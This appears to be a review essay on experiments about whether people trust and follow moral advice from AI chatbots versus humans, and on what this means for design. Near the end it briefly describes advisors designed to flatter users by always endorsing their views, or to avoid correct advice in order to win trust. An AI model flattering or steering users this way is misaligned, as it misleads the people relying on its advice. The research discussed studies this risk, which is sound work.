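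People may also use the wording of an answer to guess whether an AI wrote it. In *A moral Turing test*, 230 participants read answers to 60 everyday and moral scenarios, written by people or GPT-3.5 models. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the AI answers came from an earlier model and 71% when they came from a later one. The researchers also trained a classifier to find which words predicted participants' responses. Words associated with weighing harms and benefits, such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", predicted disagreement, while "murder", often used to say that murder is always wrong, predicted agreement. Participants still treated words such as "save" and "sacrificing" as signs of AI after the researchers used a model to shorten the AI's answers and add typos.

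The researchers suggest that people may reject cost-benefit reasoning because they expect it from AI. However, cost-benefit words often appeared in answers about directly harming one person to save others, where people tend to reject the utilitarian option anyway. The words may therefore have predicted disagreement because of the scenario rather than the reasoning. Disagreeing with an answer was also linked to believing that an AI wrote it, but participants may have attributed answers to a machine because they disliked them.

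People may also recognize AI answers because they seem better than human ones. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had American adults compare moral evaluations by humans and GPT-4 without telling them that an AI had written any. Participants rated GPT-4's reasoning as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy, and then identified the source more often than chance. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to writing style and notes that the human answers came from undergraduates.

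Whether AI really is more utilitarian than people depends on the model. In *A moral Turing test*, the GPT-3.5 models were no more utilitarian than the human respondents, and the later one was less so in dilemmas involving direct personal harm. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim found that GPT-4 was "outright utilitarian" in trolley-type dilemmas and that instructions to decide on deontological grounds had essentially no effect. These models are old, so the results don't show whether the public is right about current ones.

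### Intelligence and expected morality

People's expectations of AI also depend on how intelligent they believe it to be. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies, with 3,895 participants, on whether people infer morality from intelligence. The paper contrasts this inference with the orthogonality thesis, the claim in AI safety research that an agent's intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a smarter machine need not have better goals.

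Some of the studies compared descriptions of more and less intelligent agents. Others described a breakthrough that made an AI called OmegaAI, or a man called Tom, far more intelligent, and participants rated the agent before and after. Myers and Everett separated moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and be fair, to find out what people meant by "moral". They defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are.

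Even on this definition, participants expected greater intelligence to improve moral motivation. In one study of 362 people, the breakthrough raised ratings of the AI's moral motivation by 1.07 standard deviations and Tom's by 0.56. It raised trust in the AI by 1.05 standard deviations but had no clear effect on trust in Tom. In the last study, participants said directly that a jump in intelligence would make an AI more moral and trustworthy, but also more dangerous.

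In two pilot studies, though, participants on average rated AI as less moral than a human, on a scale from −3 (much less moral) to +3 (much more). In the first, those who read that experts expected AI to become far more intelligent than any human rated future AI at −1.16, compared with −1.65 among those who read that AI would never match human intelligence. In the second, participants who read that OmegaAI had identified a promising vaccine rated it at −0.76. None of the nine studies tested whether people expect utilitarian advice, but a general doubt about AI's morality could help explain why participants in Studies 1 and 2 trusted AI advisors less whichever kind of advice they gave.

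## Later experiments: whether people follow AI moral advice, and what this means for design

In Studies 1 and 2, participants judged each dilemma only before they read the advice, so Myers and Everett could measure what people said about an advisor but not whether its advice changed anyone's mind. In their review *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish between thinking a system is trustworthy, being willing to rely on it, and actually relying on it. These often don't match. Some people say they trust a system but never use it, while others call AI untrustworthy and still revise their moral judgments after reading its advice.

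Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied this second pattern in three experiments with UK participants. They used everyday dilemmas instead of sacrificial ones, which few people need advice about. In one dilemma, a person agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Each dilemma has a selfish option and an altruistic one, so these experiments don't compare utilitarian with deontological advice.

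### The advisor's label and track record

In the first experiment, 189 participants read six dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote all the advice, but some participants read that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who "holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants then moved a slider to show what they thought should be done, from −50 (the selfish option) to +50 (the altruistic one).

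Participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100). They also rated him as more trustworthy, but only when the advice was altruistic. Labelling the advice as coming from Shields or ChatGPT had no detectable effect on how much it swayed their answers (p = .70). With either label, people who read selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 to 15 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice.

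Landes and colleagues conclude that the two advisors were equally persuasive, but the experiment was too small to establish that. The margin of error on the difference between the labels is about 11 points either way, almost as large as the effect of the advice itself. This was also the only one of the three experiments they did not preregister.

The second experiment, with 490 participants, is a stronger test of whether an advisor's reputation matters. Participants first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then tried out "AdviceAI", which they were told was an experimental system but was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions. They typed in two problems of their own and read its replies, then saw its advice on another dilemma. Some participants got sensible advice, while others got useless advice. For example, one person who asked about teammates who weren't doing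 their share got a suggestion of daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the sensible version's advice at 38.0 and the useless version's at −33.4.

AdviceAI then appeared to give advice on the dilemma that participants had judged at the start, and they judged it again. This advice was the same whether AdviceAI had earlier been sensible or useless. The table shows the average change in participants' answers, calculated from the published coefficients. Negative numbers are moves towards the selfish option.

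| AdviceAI's earlier advice | After selfish advice | After altruistic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | −17.6 | +6.2 |
| Useless | −17.6 | +11.5 |

A good track record did not make AdviceAI more persuasive. The gap between the effects of selfish and altruistic advice was 24 points when its earlier advice had been sensible and 29 when it had been useless, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .298). Given the margin of error, a good record could have widened the gap by about 5 points at most. A good record may not have helped partly because people forgive bad advice quickly. After the useless version gave one piece of normal advice, its average quality rating rose to 0.6, still 30 points below the sensible version's.

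Selfish advice changed answers more than altruistic advice. The review raises the possibility that some people follow AI more readily when it recommends what suits them. A simpler explanation is that most people start on the altruistic side, so they have much less room to move toward altruism than toward selfishness. In the third experiment, the average answer before any advice was about 25, halfway from the midpoint to the altruistic end.

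### Recommendations with and without reasons

In the third experiment, all 663 participants used the sensible version of AdviceAI and then received selfish advice about the dilemma they had already judged. One group got the reasons used in the earlier experiments, for example that the extra $100 could pay for education and that the uncle would understand. A second group got the recommendation without reasons, plus a neutral summary of the dilemma to keep the length the same. A third group got absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

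The bare recommendation moved answers 6.9 points towards the selfish option. Going by the published averages, the recommendation with good reasons moved them about 10 points, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The recommendation with absurd reasons moved answers 6.9 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it, but the absurd advice was clearly less persuasive than the bare recommendation (F(1, 441) = 43.70, p < .001).

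Landes and colleagues interpret these results as moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because an advisor holds it rather than because one has weighed the reasons. They compare this to how most people believe, without checking, a physicist who tells them that there are more than four phases of matter. By contrast, if a friend points out that a downhill mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable on a flat commute, people can see for themselves that the friend is right. If participants had been weighing AdviceAI's reasons, they should have moved further when it gave good ones. Since they apparently didn't, Landes and colleagues argue that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and go along with it if nothing looks wrong.

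Many philosophers think deference is more troubling in ethics than in physics. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a priest or an ethics professor said so seems to be missing something, even if the belief is true. Critics of moral deference say it stunts moral understanding and makes a person's convictions less their own. Landes and colleagues think deferring to language models is worse still, because they produce likely sequences of words and have no commitment to truth. This argument is less convincing, because people sensibly rely on thermometers, which have no such commitment either. But anyone can check a thermometer against another one, and there is no comparable check on a moral verdict. Some defenders of artificial moral advisors care mainly about whether people end up making better decisions, and would welcome deference to an advisor that was reliably better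 than its users.

### Whether participants really deferred

Landes and colleagues describe a similar result that Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026) obtained independently. Participants in *Justification optional* read about one sacrificial dilemma and saw what looked like a screenshot of ChatGPT giving a recommendation, with or without a short argument. The argument made no difference to how far they followed the recommendation. The finding that a bare recommendation can change people's answers therefore doesn't rest only on the laptop and used-car cases.

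It is less certain that good reasons add nothing. The published figures imply that the true advantage of good reasons over no reasons in the third experiment could be anywhere from about −1 to 7 points. If it were 7 points, adding good reasons would double the effect of a recommendation without reasons.

The reasons were also poorly suited to the test. Anyone deciding whether to sell a laptop for $200 or $300 already knows the main argument for $300, and the "no reasons" text repeated it by recommending "the choice where you sell the laptop for more money". In the first experiment, participants rated the quality of selfish advice at 39 out of 100 on average. People might ignore weak and obvious arguments but respond to a strong one they hadn't thought of. Participants did read the reasons closely enough to reject the absurd ones.

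Deference also doesn't explain the second experiment well. People who defer usually think the advisor knows better, and Landes and colleagues themselves treated sensitivity to the advisor's quality as one sign of deference. But participants followed an advisor that had just recommended interpretive dance as readily as one that had been helpful. The recommendation may have worked more like an anchor, pulling answers towards it whatever its source, or like permission to choose an option that participants already found tempting. In the third experiment, most participants said that AdviceAI had not affected their answer and rejected the idea that its recommendation was itself a reason to change their mind, so if they were deferring, they were unaware of it.

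Two more groups would help settle the question, one that answered twice without advice and one that read the reasons without a recommendation. If reasons alone moved people as much as reasons plus a recommendation, deference would be a poor explanation. Everett may be giving reasons a larger role too. The Trust in Moral Machines lab's *EASP General Meeting 2026 Presentations* (2026) lists his July talk as "People attend to moral reasons when responding to AI advice", though a title is weak evidence of what he now thinks.

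### Persuasion in other countries and settings

The largest study of persuasion by artificial moral advisors is *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures*, by Scott Claessens, Everett and colleagues, which covered 12 countries. Participants trusted AI less than humans but still moved their judgments towards its advice, and according to the review, they did so about as much as for human advice. This makes it much less likely that the first result from Landes and colleagues was due to chance in a small sample.

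Participants moved towards AI advice especially when it was deontological, which was also the kind of advice they trusted more. Stated trust therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether people will follow a human more than an AI, but a better guide to which advice they will follow. People may both trust deontological advice more and move towards it more easily because it fits their existing intuitions.

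Wolff reports a related asymmetry in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg. In its fourth study, participants made a decision, received advice from an AI or a human, and decided again. Opposing advice made them much more likely to change their decision, particularly when they had first chosen the utilitarian option in a sacrificial dilemma. Across four studies, Wolff found no meaningful difference in how persuasive AI and human advisors were. How helpful participants found the advice predicted whether they changed their minds.

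Utilitarian advice can also be persuasive. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed in 2023 that people adjusted their judgments of trolley cases to match advice written by ChatGPT, whether they believed it came from a chatbot or a human expert. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 American military cadets spent three months working on command exercises with an assistant, either a person (21 cadets) or a talking humanoid robot (41 cadets). They then chose among five options for trading soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would result in about six million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the civilians about four million.

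The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, and 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 with a human assistant changed their answer. The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. Just over half of the 30 returned to their original answer. No group answered three times without advice, and the utilitarian advice always came first, so some of these changes may reflect second thoughts or a wish to cooperate. Still, few of the cadets who changed their answer seem to have reached a settled view. The sample of 62 people is too small to rule out a moderate difference between the robot and the human.

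Low stated trust may matter more when people choose whom to ask. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 642 participants read ethical dilemmas that readers had sent to the New York Times. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% said they would rather hear from a human expert than an AI. Among those who then saw both the columnist's answer and GPT-4's, correctly labelled, 53.2% preferred the human's. Without labels, 46.3% did. The question also changed, from whose advice participants would like to receive to which answer was more useful, so seeing good AI advice may not explain all of the drop from 72.6%. But once people could read the answers, the labels seem to have raised the preference for the human by only about seven percentage points.

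### Design for trust and design for good advice

Myers and Everett warn that developers could make an advisor more trusted by having it avoid utilitarian advice, even when that advice is right. Suppose a hospital has too few ventilators and would save more lives by giving them to the patients most likely to recover. An advisor designed to please might talk instead about its duty to every patient. The 12-country results suggest that people are also readier to follow deontological advice from an AI, so users could be especially likely to adopt the mistakes of an advisor they like.

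Tailoring advice to the user is attractive for a similar reason. Agreement strongly predicted trust in Studies 1 and 2, so an advisor that always endorsed its user's view would probably earn excellent ratings. Myers and Everett object that this would be flattery. The review cites early evidence that flattering AI strengthens people's biases and that people see it as more intelligent and more moral. In the persuasion experiments, participants often moved towards advice that contradicted their first answer, which weakens any argument that developers need to flatter users to influence them. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would work from the user's own principles without having to flatter them. For example, it could tell a user who values honesty that a lie they are planning is wrong.

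Myers and Everett also see a possible benefit in AI advisors. A person who recommends instrumental harm risks looking callous, and may keep quiet even when the option deserves discussion. An AI has no friendships to lose, and participants in Study 2 seemed to penalize it less than a human for such advice. It might therefore raise an unpopular option that nobody on a hospital committee wants to mention.

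This is a good reason for an AI to mention the option, but a much weaker reason to recommend it. If a bare recommendation moves people as much as a reasoned one, committee members might accept a drastic measure without thinking it through. They might also feel less responsible for it. The review describes an experiment in which people felt less responsible for decisions in a simulated drone strike when an AI had assisted them. The cadet study recommends that advisors present competing values side by side, which would at least prevent the most recent recommendation from deciding the matter. None of these experiments tested whether that leads to better judgments.

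All three proposals depend on the review's distinction between being trusted and deserving trust. A system deserves trust if it is competent, honest and well behaved. People decide whether to trust it based on the cues they notice, so developers can build a reliable system but cannot make people trust it. Everett and colleagues therefore reject the assumption that more trust in AI is better. They want people to trust a system only as much as it deserves, and they warn that companies could use a "trustworthy" label to win trust that their products don't deserve.

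People say they trust AI advisors less than humans, but the persuasion results suggest that this caution offers little protection once someone has read the advice. It may discourage people from asking an AI for moral advice, though many already use chatbots for other things and may get such advice in passing. Participants did resist advice backed by sentient laptops, but harmful advice from a fluent chatbot is unlikely to look as ridiculous.

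Adding explanations may not help much either, if people accept a recommendation that merely looks reasonable. Designers could instead leave out the recommendation. Lara and Deckers (2020) proposed a Socratic assistant that would question users about their moral views and leave the conclusion to them. Users would have less to defer to, though well-chosen questions can also steer them towards an answer. Tim-Dorian Knöchel, a doctoral student in Everett's lab, presented a poster at the same July conference arguing that trust in artificial moral advisors depends on how they assist people.
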